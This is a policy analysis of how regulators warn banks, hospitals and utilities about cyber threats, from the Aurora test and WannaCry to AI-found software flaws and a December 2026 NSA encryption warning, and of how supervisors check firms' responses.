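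By then NERC had built much of its present alert system, including mandatory replies to the two higher levels of alert. It had also compiled a contact list of the 1,800 companies, having discovered only through a bungled warning that it did not know whom to contact.

FERC could rely on a quick advisory that companies were free to ignore, or on a binding standard that took years to write. NERC had an emergency procedure for writing a standard within 60 days, but using it would have publicised the weakness before utilities had fixed it. Kelliher therefore asked Congress to let FERC issue temporary orders when a security or intelligence agency identified a threat. Congress did not act that year, and in 2015 it gave an emergency power to the energy secretary instead.

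NERC issued another Aurora alert in October 2010, more than three years after the test. This time it recommended both how to engineer protective equipment and how to secure access to it. SC Magazine's *NERC requiring power companies to mitigate Aurora flaw* presented these protections as compulsory, although NERC's alerts can only require recipients to reply.

### WannaCry and the NHS

English hospitals received a much simpler warning in 2017. On 17 March NHS Digital, then the health service's technology agency, emailed them an alert to install a Windows patch that Microsoft had released that month. In April hackers published a tool that exploited the flaw, and on 28 April NHS Digital sent a second alert. On 12 May, eight weeks after the first alert, the WannaCry ransomware used the flaw to lock computers around the world and demand payment.

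According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services. It locked devices at 34 of them. The other 46 had no locked devices but were still disrupted, for example because they had shut down their email as a precaution. WannaCry also infected 595 family doctors' practices. NHS England estimated that the NHS had cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. Five trusts had to send some emergency patients elsewhere. The disruption could have been worse if a security researcher had not found a way to stop the software on the evening the attack began.

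The alerts named the flaw and the remedy, so trusts, unlike the utilities, did not have to guess what to do. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which the patch was available. Older machines were harder to fix, and some scanners depended on their manufacturers for updates. But even a trust that could not patch could have kept WannaCry out by managing its firewalls properly.

Before 12 May, nobody in central government knew which trusts had acted on an alert, because the Department of Health had no formal way to check. NHS Digital had carried out 88 voluntary inspections. No trust had passed, and NHS Digital could not order any of them to fix the problems. Its review later found that the trusts following its advice were mostly those that already had fairly good security, so the warnings were least effective at trusts with weaker security.

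Trusts also received a lot of alerts. After the attack, NHS leaders asked every board to make sure that its trust had acted on all 39 alerts NHS Digital had issued between March and May, about three a week. A small IT team could easily have missed the most important one.

Within hours of the attack, officials introduced the missing check by telling trusts to confirm by midnight that they had installed the patch or, if WannaCry had already hit them, repaired the damage. By Sunday evening, 44% of family doctors' practices had patched their computers with help from NHS England and their IT suppliers. Installing the patch had therefore never been the obstacle for ordinary office computers. But a supervisor could not expect people to work through a weekend for each routine alert as they would in a national emergency.

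The attack also made it harder to deliver warnings. Many trusts had lost their email or switched it off, and some never received a 14 May message advising them not to pay the ransom. Managers used the telephone, and staff shared information on WhatsApp. A supervisor that normally sends warnings by email needs another way to reach a hospital during an attack.

An earlier, vaguer warning had received an even weaker response. In July 2016 two official reviews warned the Department of Health that cyberattacks could cut hospitals off from patient records. They recommended that every organisation show it was improving its security, including by replacing old operating systems. This was much more like a capability warning than the patch alerts were, because it described a danger without identifying a particular flaw. The department had some work under way but did not publish a formal response until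 July 2017, two months after WannaCry.

### Heartbleed and Log4Shell

Three days after the Heartbleed flaw became public on 7 April 2014, American bank regulators issued a joint statement about it through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, where they coordinate their supervision. Heartbleed was in OpenSSL, a free encryption library used by a large share of the world's websites. It let attackers read pieces of a server's memory, which could contain passwords and encryption keys, usually without leaving a trace.

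The regulators told banks to patch as soon as possible and to make sure that their suppliers did too. They also told banks to assume that attackers might have the old encryption keys, and to consider replacing those keys. The statement was specific and early, but the regulators set no deadline and did not ask banks to reply. They do not appear to have published how many banks complied.

A team led by the computer scientist Zakir Durumeric measured the response on the wider web by scanning popular websites. It found that 73% of the vulnerable sites had installed the patch, but only about 10% had replaced their security certificates. One in seven of the sites that replaced them reused the old key, which made the replacement pointless.

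The same team tested whether direct warnings help by emailing the operators of some servers that were still vulnerable and waiting before contacting the rest. About 40% of the first group patched over the next several days, compared with 27% of those who had not yet received an email. The emails increased patching even after weeks of headlines, but most operators who received one still did not patch in that time.

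Log4Shell, a flaw in the Log4j logging tool, became public around 10 December 2021. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, alerted its members that month. New York's Department of Financial Services wrote to the firms it regulates on 17 December, telling them to assess their exposure, fix affected systems and check on their suppliers. It also reminded them to report serious incidents within 72 hours, but they did not have to report whether they had fixed the flaw.

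Also on 17 December, CISA set stricter terms for civilian federal departments, giving them until 23 December to fix or remove affected software on systems exposed to the internet and until 28 December to report what they had found. A bank's IT manager, by contrast, might not have to discuss Log4j until the next examination.

The outcome was better than many experts had feared. In July 2022 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and company experts, reported that it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j. It is hard to tell how much the warnings helped, because criminals may have had easier ways to break in. The board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for a decade or longer.

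### A list with deadlines

In November 2021, a month before Log4Shell, CISA started a public catalogue of flaws that attackers were known to be using. Federal civilian agencies had to fix each flaw by a set date, normally within two weeks for new flaws and, when the catalogue began, six months for older ones. Banks, hospitals and utilities could use the catalogue but did not have to.

Every entry in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities has a date, so outsiders can measure how quickly organisations fix the listed flaws. CISA reported in 2023 that federal agencies fixed listed flaws an average of nine days faster than unlisted ones, and 36 days faster on systems facing the internet. Bitsight, a security ratings company that scans organisations from outside, found in 2024 that half of listed flaws were still open after 174 days, compared with 621 days for unlisted flaws.

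These comparisons probably overstate the catalogue's effect. CISA lists only flaws that attackers already use, and firms have good reason to fix those first whether or not anyone lists them. The federal deadlines may have helped, but the figures do not distinguish their effect from that of the attacks.

Most organisations were slow to fix even flaws on a public list. Verizon's 2024 Data Breach Investigations Report found that they took about 55 days after a patch came out to fix half of their listed flaws. 85% were still open after 30 days, and 8% after a year. Attackers typically began scanning the internet for a listed flaw within five days. These figures date from two years before Mythos Preview and cover flaws that had a name, a patch and official confirmation that criminals were using them.

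### Where the comparison with AI fails

CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue only if it has an official identification number and a clear remedy, and there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it. A new model's ability to find flaws meets none of these conditions, so no bank can report that it has "completed" its response to Mythos Preview.

The Aurora warning is a closer parallel to warnings about frontier AI, but utilities could inspect their equipment to determine whether they had the problem. NERC estimated that 25% to 30% did not have it because of how they had installed their protective systems. A bank cannot rule out flaws that nobody has found yet. The danger from Aurora also changed little from year to year, whereas AISI saw Mythos Preview improve within weeks, so a bank's answer about AI will go out of date sooner than a utility's answer about Aurora did.

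A supervisor can still ask FERC's questions about preparations. It could ask a bank which systems the bank cannot patch within a week, what it is doing about them, when it will finish, and why any are excluded from that work. The European Central Bank's request for action plans in July 2026 came close to this. A general question such as "Are you prepared for frontier AI?" would produce the same reassuring answers as NERC's survey.

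Regulators have to settle how they will keep companies' answers confidential before a warning arrives. FERC spent almost four months on a plan to require utilities to answer its questions, then dropped it, largely because utilities did not trust it with a list of their weak points. A bank supervisor already has rules for keeping such answers secret, but an agency that has never examined a hospital's network would have to earn hospitals' trust while the time to fix the weaknesses was running out.

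Clearances could become an obstacle again. US agencies' tests of new models under the June executive order are to be classified, and few hospital security chiefs will be allowed to read the results. The agencies could prepare an unclassified version from the start, as Homeland Security did with Aurora, but they would also have to let recipients share it.

Checking whether organisations have installed a patch helps only if the patch exists. Family doctors' practices could protect thousands of computers over a weekend in 2017 because Microsoft had written the patch two months earlier. If an AI model finds a flaw in a hospital's records system and the system's maker has closed, an order to patch by midnight will not help.

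## The encryption warning of December 2026, step by step

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the government's most sensitive systems to replace their encryption sooner, because AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the methods in use. The NSA did not say which methods. The spring warnings were mostly about software flaws, which a supplier can patch. These weaknesses are in the mathematics, so banks, hospitals and utilities have to switch to different methods, which official timetables give them years to do.

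### What public-key encryption does for a bank

A customer's banking app has to agree on a temporary secret key with the bank over a network where others may be listening. Public-key encryption makes this possible. In its simplest form, the bank publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps private a second key that unlocks it. Once the app and the bank have agreed on the temporary key, a faster kind of encryption uses it to protect the balance and the payments.

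The bank can also sign messages with its private key. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce it. Signatures let a phone confirm that it has reached the real bank and another bank confirm that a payment instruction is genuine. A criminal who could work out the private key from the public one could read the bank's encrypted messages or forge its signatures.

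RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two most common families, rely on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. Anyone can multiply the primes 53 and 61 to get 3,233, but finding the two primes from 3,233 takes longer. A typical RSA key uses a number of more than 600 digits, which no ordinary computer can factor with any published method. Elliptic-curve cryptography uses a different calculation that gives the same protection with shorter keys, and it is the default in modern browsers and smartphones (Sabin and Olson, 2026, *Tech giants join U.S. in urgent encryption warning*).

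In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Nobody has built one, but the US standards agency NIST has published replacement methods, known as post-quantum cryptography, since 2024. The main ones use lattices, which are grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given spot is very hard, as far as anyone knows, even for a quantum computer. A bank that has fully switched to these methods no longer depends on RSA or elliptic curves, so it is also protected if an AI model finds a way to attack those older methods with ordinary computers.

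Some data needs the new protection well before an attack is possible. Spies can copy encrypted traffic now and keep it until they can read it, a practice the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) calls "harvest now, decrypt later". A mortgage file copied in 2026 may still be useful to a blackmailer in 2032, whereas a one-time login code will be worthless within minutes.

### Published papers and secret findings

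On Monday 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the replacement methods. Its unreleased models had found a new theoretical attack on the standards ML-KEM, used to agree on secret keys, and ML-DSA, used for signatures. Independent cryptographers reviewed the work and found that the attack would need a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which were already impractical. They called its scale "galactic", according to ABC News' *'Do not ignore this'* (2026). Anthropic agreed that there were no practical consequences yet, but said the papers lowered its long-term confidence in this type of lattice.

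The findings behind the NSA's warning are still secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. Private talks had been going on since the summer. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the companies' unpublished results had prompted the warning.

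The papers gave banks a small reason to doubt the new methods, but the secret findings gave them a larger reason to abandon the old ones. A bank that knew only about the papers might have decided to wait before switching. The companies did not say publicly until 5 December that the papers and the findings were unrelated.

### Timeline

Times are London time. "By" means that a news report or statement had appeared by then, so the event itself was earlier.

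| Date | Time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | | AI developers and the US government discuss encryption in private |
| Some weeks before 3 December | | The NSA reportedly asks OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research |
| 30 November | By 04:30 | The Bank of England has urged firms at an industry roundtable to act quickly |
| 30 November | | Anthropic publishes its lattice papers |
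| 1 December | | The head of Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority tells MPs that firms need contingency plans; the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) keeps its migration dates |
| 2 December | | The Bank of England presses lenders at the first meeting of its Systemic Resilience Council |
| 2 December | By 18:37 | The NSA publishes its advisory |
| 2 December | By 20:19 | The NSA, the cyber agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director say there is no "immediate and widespread threat" |
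| 3 December | By 06:48 | Eight technology companies have backed the government's advice |
| 3 December | | NIST promises an earlier date for retiring old methods; the New York Times reports the request to pause research |
| 5 December | Around 17:20 | Anthropic and OpenAI publish a joint statement |

The eight companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Their statement appeared late on Wednesday evening, US time. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, confirmed that the company had received a briefing and wrote, "No, we can't give you all the details yet" (quoted in ABC News, *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026).

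### What Britain's bank supervisor knew

Katharine Braddick, chief executive of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), gave her warning to Parliament's Treasury Committee on Tuesday 1 December, the day before the NSA's. She said regulators were concerned about recent cryptographic research and asked banks and insurers to prepare contingency plans for weaknesses in their encryption, according to Business Quarter's *Regulators urge banks to prepare for encryption risks* (2026). That article came out more than five hours before the timeline's first report of the NSA's advisory, so Braddick was not reacting to the American announcement.

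She gave her warning in spoken evidence at a parliamentary hearing, and neither Business Quarter nor Reuters mentions a letter to firms. Her remarks gave examiners less to check than a supervisory letter would have, and a bank's security chief could easily have missed them.

Braddick spoke a day after Anthropic published its papers, and the reports do not show that she knew about the secret findings. The Bank of England, which includes the PRA, had been pressing firms even earlier. *Bank of England warns UK firms to act now on quantum security* (Clancy, 2026) reported the Bank's call for speed while it was still Sunday evening in California. The Bank may have had private information from Washington or the NCSC. But it had already named the move to new encryption as a priority in its review of financial stability risks, so its urgency does not prove that anyone had briefed it.

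On Wednesday the Bank told lenders to move faster than earlier timelines had required, according to two people cited in a Reuters report that The News International relayed in *Bank of England urges lenders to upgrade quantum security without delay* (2026). The council that met that day includes regulators and senior people from financial firms and infrastructure providers. Smaller lenders that weren't at the meeting could read about the message two days later, in a news report with unnamed sources. In April, community banks had learned about the Washington meeting on Mythos in much the same way.

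Other financial authorities commented on Thursday. Switzerland's regulator, FINMA, told firms to plan their migration early, citing its own survey, which had found that many lacked concrete plans. Martin Moloney, deputy secretary general of the Financial Stability Board, said it was "not obvious or clear how we get to where we need to" on supervision, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Global finance watchdogs struggle to mitigate growing cyber risks*. He explained that governments treat decryption as a matter of national security and may disagree about what to do. He also doubted that making banks hold more capital would help, since capital absorbs losses but does not stop forged payments.

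### The American sector authorities

The NSA addressed its advisory to the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems, a group that excludes most banks and hospitals. In their joint statement, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director did mention finance, energy and health care. They said that leading companies in these sectors were responsible for providing secure services, and that the administration was "substantially increasing its engagement" with them.

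Sabin and Olson, Otto (2026) in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, and Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds* mention no separate notice from the Federal Reserve, the other bank regulators, FS-ISAC, the grid authorities or the Department of Health and Human Services. These bodies may still have sent warnings privately, since FS-ISAC and the electricity centre E-ISAC send much of their material through members' portals, and bank examiners can telephone a bank. But a small hospital that followed the news would have found general advice from security agencies and nothing about its own equipment.

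American banks were already getting less direction from Washington than from elsewhere. In September, *Is the U.S. Banking System Ready for a Post-Quantum Future?* (Meghji, 2026) argued that their firmest deadline for changing encryption came from the payments network Swift and foreign supervisors. A large American bank with a London office may therefore have received its most pointed December warning from the Bank of England.

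### Urgent advice and old deadlines

In its guidance, the NSA told organisations to list the public-key methods they use, modernise the systems that manage their keys, decide what to do about equipment they cannot update, and move web connections to TLS 1.3, the latest version of the protocol that secures them. Equipment matters because a cash machine or an electricity meter may keep the same encryption for its whole working life. A bank could start on all these steps without knowing the secret findings.

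The guidance was less clear about what was wrong. The NSA told operators to find and remove several encryption methods that it does not approve for national security systems, including some that many websites use. According to Matishak and Martin, the agency did not say that anyone had broken or weakened these methods. It suggested larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a possible stopgap for systems that could not yet change.

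Outside experts tried to work out the rest. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, inferred from the NSA's list that the discovery might be a way to attack 256-bit elliptic curves without a quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that someone had "broken" P-256, one of the most common such curves. Prince advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the announcements and called the move a strategic priority rather than an emergency. Soghoian (2026) collected these comments in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*.

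The word "broken" added to the alarm because cryptographers use it more loosely than bankers do. The best published attack on P-256 takes a 39-digit number of steps. Cryptographers could call the curve broken if someone found a method a million times faster, but that method would still take a 33-digit number of steps, which no existing computer could finish. A bank that heard "broken" might think its customers' payments were already exposed.

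Rumours spread online that the banking system was days or weeks from being vulnerable (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*). By Thursday, experts were saying there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still wanted businesses to adopt the new methods quickly (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

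Despite the urgency, the NCSC kept its timetable, under which organisations should finish planning by 2028, upgrade their most important systems by 2031 and complete the change by 2035. Its head, Richard Horne, said on 2 December that organisations with sensitive data or critical systems should speed up, but recommended a "measured approach" for most users. A large bank clearly belongs in the faster group. CFi.CN's *AI威胁银行加密安全 英央行敦促加速后量子升级* (2026) reports that the Bank of England wants systemically important banks to upgrade before the 2031 date, but gives no new deadline.

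President Trump had already tightened the US federal timetable with an order in June. Reporters disagree about its final deadline. Otto writes that the order moved the deadline for completing the transition from 2035 to 2030, while Matishak and Martin write that agencies still have until 2035, with earlier dates for the most valuable systems. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) is closer to the second account, with dates of 2030 and 2031 for certain uses of high-value systems. In a separate memo, *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026), the White House tells agencies to remove as much quantum risk "as feasible" by the end of 2030. These dates apply to federal agencies, so they do not determine when a community bank has to finish.

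NIST could have cleared up some of the confusion because it writes the civilian standards. Late on 3 December it said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and would soon publish a more aggressive timetable for retiring older standards. But Soghoian notes that this confidence appeared to refer to Anthropic's published papers, and NIST did not name any method affected by the secret findings. Firms now knew a new deadline was coming but could not yet budget for it.

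### The request to pause research

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Neither the companies nor the NSA had confirmed the request when Faisal wrote about the report the next day. VandeHei also describes a request and says it is unclear whether all the developers complied. But Soghoian, citing a Reuters report of 6 December, writes that the NSA had already shut the research down. The agency had also proposed requiring security clearances for future work and giving itself a "first look" at the results.

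Officials feared that China could steal the research and use it to make its own progress on breaking encryption, according to VandeHei. VandeHei also says the developers had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Anyone who stole the method would save years of work but would still need the computers.

On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses that "have always existed" in the underlying mathematics. They said they had promptly reported these to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They also said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

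The companies did not announce a pause. They defended testing models for these abilities before release, arguing that finding a weakness early gives defenders time, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries. But they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they were adding safeguards to stop the models from helping develop attacks. They also brought forward their own migration from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner.

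That date was probably the most useful new information for a bank. Anthropic and OpenAI know the weaknesses, and they chose to finish at least three years before the NCSC's date for priority systems. But they are young technology companies with fewer old machines than a bank, so a bank should not assume it could safely match their date.

### How much to tell firms

Secrecy is easier to justify here than for most software flaws, because no bank can replace all its encryption in the 90 days that software makers often get to write a patch. Full publication would give attackers a method years before many organisations had removed the weakness. Even naming the affected algorithm would help a foreign laboratory, which could then focus its own AI models on that algorithm.

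Banks can also do a lot without the details. The recommended replacement is the same whatever the weakness is, and every bank has to start by finding where it uses public-key encryption. That search has to cover suppliers' products and connections to other banks, so it could easily take months.

After that, a bank has to decide what to replace first. If only elliptic curves are weak, an old system that uses 3,072-bit RSA can probably wait. If an attack costs millions of dollars per key, the bank should start with the few keys that authorise large payments between institutions. If an attack is cheap, ordinary customer connections are at risk too. If attacks are years away, long-lived confidential data comes first, because spies can store it now and decrypt it later. The keys that sign payments and software updates become just as urgent when an attack is months away.

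A bank that does not know any of this may try to replace everything at once. Soghoian fears a rushed version of the Y2K upgrade, without the years of planning and testing, and cites the recent outage at the Federal Aviation Administration as an example of the disruption network changes can cause. A failed upgrade could take down a payments system while the mathematical attack is still impractical. He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak, and to have NIST rather than the NSA speak publicly on its behalf. He understands that the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy.

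The secrecy may also have hid more from defenders than from spies. Valsorda needed only the NSA's public list to form a theory about elliptic curves, and a foreign intelligence agency employs people who can do the same, but a hospital's IT manager usually can't. Officials made a similar mistake after the Aurora test in 2007, when they kept details from the engineers who had to protect the generators.

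The NSA and the NCSC could have kept the method secret but published the order in which to do the work, such as "replace these curves before RSA" or "protect payment-signing keys first". This would have given adversaries a clue, but the NSA's list had already done so. If the agencies thought publishing the order was too dangerous, they could have shared it with bank supervisors in confidence. Hospitals and small utilities would have been harder to reach that way, because most have no examiner.

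## What supervised firms did with the warnings

As of early December 2026, no financial supervisor appears to have published figures on whether its firms were fixing flaws faster than before Mythos Preview. Most of the public evidence comes from what firms tell their supervisors about their own progress. These accounts are good evidence of where the work is delayed but weaker evidence of how much firms have done, because few would tell a supervisor that they had ignored its letter.

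### What British firms told the FCA

After the UK authorities' joint statement in May, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked firms how they were using and testing frontier models, and how they were preparing for attackers to use them. In its review, published in early September, the FCA used phrases such as "several firms" and did not state how many firms it asked, how it chose them or how many made each point. It did not report inspecting any firm's systems, so the review summarises what firms told it.

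Firms mainly reported that models now find flaws faster than people can deal with them. Suppose a model flags a thousand possible flaws in a bank's software. A specialist has to check which of them an attacker could use. For each genuine flaw, someone then has to take responsibility, an engineer has to write or obtain a fix, and another team has to test it and find a safe time to install it. If only two people at the bank can do the initial checks, a better model just makes their queue longer. Firms told the FCA that even after experts had rejected a substantial share of the findings, the genuine ones put considerable pressure on repair teams.

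Some firms ran a small trial to find bottlenecks in the process before using a model more widely. Several also stopped ranking repairs by severity ratings alone, because models can combine minor flaws in an attack, and now give more weight to what an attacker could reach and disrupt.

Firms also said that the choice of model mattered less than the tools, controls and experts around it. This can be true for a bank that already has more flaws than it can fix, even though Mythos Preview turned ten times as many known flaws into working attacks as Opus 4.6 in the tests. The model may matter much more to an attacker, who has no backlog of flaws to fix and needs only one that works.

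The FCA wrote the review mainly for small and medium-sized firms and introduced no new rules. The law firm Linklaters reads such reviews as a preview of the questions supervisors will ask, such as where a firm expects bottlenecks and whether it can make an urgent fix without disrupting services. The preview helps firms that want to prepare, but it also gives less diligent firms time to draft good answers.

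### The Australian roundtables

Australia's prudential regulator, APRA, and its markets regulator, ASIC, held nine roundtables in June and July. More than 600 people from over 380 organisations took part, according to the regulators' *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026). The organisations ranged from banks and pension trustees to mortgage brokers, and included technology suppliers that neither APRA nor ASIC regulates.

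The sample was large, but the information came from group discussions that included officials from both regulators, the central bank and the Treasury. A bank that was months behind on patching had little reason to say so in front of them. APRA and ASIC did not publish a survey or count how many participants had shortened their patching times.

Participants said their boards were paying more attention to frontier AI, and many said the danger became clear to them with Anthropic's blog post about Mythos. If so, they had received part of the warning from the developer before APRA or ASIC wrote to anyone. The letters may still have mattered because supervisors, unlike Anthropic, can hold directors to account at the next examination.

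The participants concluded that the industry now had to move from awareness to action, about three months after the two letters had both asked for action. They also reported that few firms had defensive AI tools they could control, measure and use at scale, and stressed that such tools could not replace basic security.

In August APRA and ASIC turned the discussions into a checklist for boards that pairs questions with the evidence a firm should be able to show. A firm that claims it can recover from an attack should have tested its backups, and a firm that relies on a supplier should have tested what it would do without that supplier. The checklist also asks whether directors have decided in advance who may shut down a service. If they would first debate this during an incident, the firm should treat it as a priority gap.

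The urgency arises because attackers can spread through a network faster than most boards could meet. Crisanto and colleagues cite figures from the security company CrowdStrike showing that in 2025 criminals took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they broke into to others on the network.

The checklist is no more specific about patching than the supervisors' letters were. It calls only for evidence that the firm fixes flaws "within acceptable timeframes".

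### The plans sent to the European Central Bank

The European Central Bank (ECB) is better placed than the FCA or APRA to describe a whole group of firms, because every bank it directly supervises had to send it an action plan. Nine days after the October deadline, it told eurozone finance ministers only that it was "now assessing these plans" and would share good practices with the industry. The ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026) does not give the number of plans that arrived on time or describe their contents.

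Claudia Buch's July letter also told banks to deal without delay with open findings from earlier inspections, targeted reviews and the ECB's 2024 cyber stress test. This request attracted less attention, but it would be easier to check than a plan, which only promises future work. The ECB already knows what the weaknesses are and which banks have them. It could publish the number of findings that banks have closed since July without naming any bank.

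*ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reported on 20 November that the ECB's latest annual review found cyber and IT deficiencies at 92% of lenders and gave nearly three-quarters of them poor scores. These figures are better evidence than the banks' own accounts because they come from supervisors' judgements. But a "deficiency" can be minor, and the percentage does not show how long any bank takes to install a patch.

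The 92% is also not a reliable measure of how the banks responded to the July letter. In the previous year's review, the ECB sent banks its draft decisions by the end of July and its final ones by the end of October (ECB, 2025). If it kept to a similar schedule in 2026, it did much of the assessment before the letter could have had any effect. The figure is more useful as a baseline for measuring later progress.

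### No material harm reported in the United States

American bank agencies have reported on whether firms were harmed, but not on how they prepared. In the Federal Reserve's annual cyber security report of 4 September, the Fed, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation said they had observed no material impacts on the financial sector from the threats it described, according to eWeek's *Fed Warns AI Can Chain Cyber Exploits* (2026).

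This was welcome news five months after Mythos Preview, and the agencies were well placed to know because banks must tell them about serious computer incidents. But an attack can badly hurt one small bank without materially affecting the sector. The absence of damage may also be because banks had improved their defences, or because criminals did not yet have good enough models or were busy with easier targets.

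CrowdStrike said in October that someone in China had probably used a Chinese AI agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks. The American statement did not cover that period or South Korea, so the two reports do not conflict.

### What the patching figures can show

Verizon measured a fall from 38% to 26% in the share of critical flaws on the US government's list that organisations fully fixed. Its 2026 report, which Crisanto and colleagues cite, also found that exploiting software flaws had for the first time become the most common way for attackers to get in, accounting for 31% of breaches, against 13% for stolen or misused passwords.

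The figures describe 2025, so they cannot show the effect of warnings that began in April 2026. Next year's edition will cover the right period, but Verizon's figures mix many kinds of organisations, most of which never received a letter from a bank supervisor. Its list also contains known flaws, while the warnings were largely about flaws nobody had found yet.

Percentages can mislead too. A company that fixes 38 of 100 listed flaws in one year and 52 of 200 in the next has fixed more flaws, but its completion rate has fallen from 38% to 26%. If AI helps people find more flaws, many firms could fix them faster and still appear to be getting worse. Similarly, the share of breaches that begin with a software flaw can rise just because fewer begin with a stolen password.

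A fair test would follow the same banks before and after a warning and compare them with similar banks that received a different warning or none. The ECB's letter created two such groups. It went to the banks the ECB supervises directly, which are mostly those with more than €30 billion in assets. A bank with €25 billion is usually supervised by a national authority and did not have to send the ECB a plan. Researchers could compare how fast the two groups patched their internet-facing systems, which specialist companies can scan from outside.

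If the larger banks sped up more after July, the letter would be a plausible cause, but larger banks also have more money and were more likely to get access to a frontier model. Both groups had read about Mythos in April, so the comparison would measure the effect of the ECB's deadline rather than the original news, although some national authorities also sent their own requests. Researchers would also have to count outages, because otherwise a bank that patched quickly but repeatedly broke its own systems would look successful.

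Supervisors already collect some of what they would need.

| Measurement | Reading before the warnings | Reading after them | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB cyber stress test | 2024 | The ECB would have to repeat it | Banks can prepare for a test they know is coming |
| ECB annual review | 2025 | The 2026 review, at least in part | Its scores cover much more than patching |
| ECB questionnaire on IT risk | The last annual round | February 2027 | Banks answer it themselves |
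| APRA's review of AI at large firms | Late 2025 | APRA would have to repeat it | It covered only selected large firms and mostly their own use of AI |
| Outside scans | Any date with records | Any date | They miss systems inside the network |

The stress test is probably the best of these for judging recovery. Reuters' *ECB's cyber security test shows 'room for improvement' for banks* (2024) reports that the ECB, in its first stress test on cyber risk, concluded that banks had "room for improvement", starting with how they would keep working after a hack. A second test with the same scenario would show whether they had improved, but not why.

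Buch had good reason to postpone the questionnaire, but the delay was a missed opportunity because the ECB would have no early answers to compare with the previous year's.

### Whether supervisors can check

Suppose a bank tells its examiner that it installs critical patches within five days. To check, the examiner needs a complete list of the bank's machines, the date each patch came out and the date it reached each machine. The examiner also has to ask about exceptions, since a bank can meet a five-day target by exempting its oldest systems. Checking the records of 20 machines would then be a fairly good test.

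An examiner with the right skills could check a bank's claims about patching in a few days. The short IT inspections that Germany's BaFin has planned would suit this much better than a general inspection that takes months, though BaFin could not establish in a few days whether a bank would survive a serious attack.

In the United States, the number of examiners is falling. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 3 June that the administration was weakening supervision just as AI increased the danger. She cited an October 2025 report that the Federal Reserve would cut its supervision staff by 30%, and noted that the cyber agency CISA had lost almost a third of its workforce in 2025. CISA scans banks' internet-facing systems for weaknesses and gives them confidential feedback, so it could provide some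 of the independent measurements that supervisors lack.

Warren also objected to a proposal by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation to narrow the definition of an "unsafe or unsound" practice, the legal basis for much of their enforcement. Examiners would have to show that a weakness was likely to cause material financial harm to the bank, and a possible or plausible risk would not be enough. Warren argued that this is very hard to show for a flaw that nobody has yet exploited.

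Warren's point is especially strong for capability warnings, because an examiner who had to show that an attack was likely could lack the evidence until the attack happened. She is a longstanding critic of bank deregulation, though, and the agencies did write that cyber security deficiencies could still count as unsafe. Supporters of a narrower rule can also argue that examiners would waste less time on paperwork and have more for serious risks. Warren asked Bessent to respond by 16 June, including on whether the Treasury had assessed the rule's effect on cyber risk.

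Examiners also need a standard to check against. *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026) reports that US regulators had still set no formal expectations on AI and cyber risk at the end of May, though New York's state regulator had published guidance a week earlier. Examiners could still apply the general rules on IT security, but they might disagree about how quickly a firm needs to act.

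Technical skill is harder to judge from outside. eWeek notes that the Fed's September report relied on leading researchers, not the Fed's own tests, to describe what frontier models can do. In an October 2025 audit, the Fed's inspector general lowered the rating of the Board's information security programme to a level that counts as "not effective". The auditors found weaknesses in mobile devices and in how the Board classified confidential supervisory information. The Fed said that the remaining problems were mostly in governance and that it was reorganising the programme. The audit did not assess bank examiners, but banks that give the Fed lists of their unpatched systems have good reason to care how it stores them.

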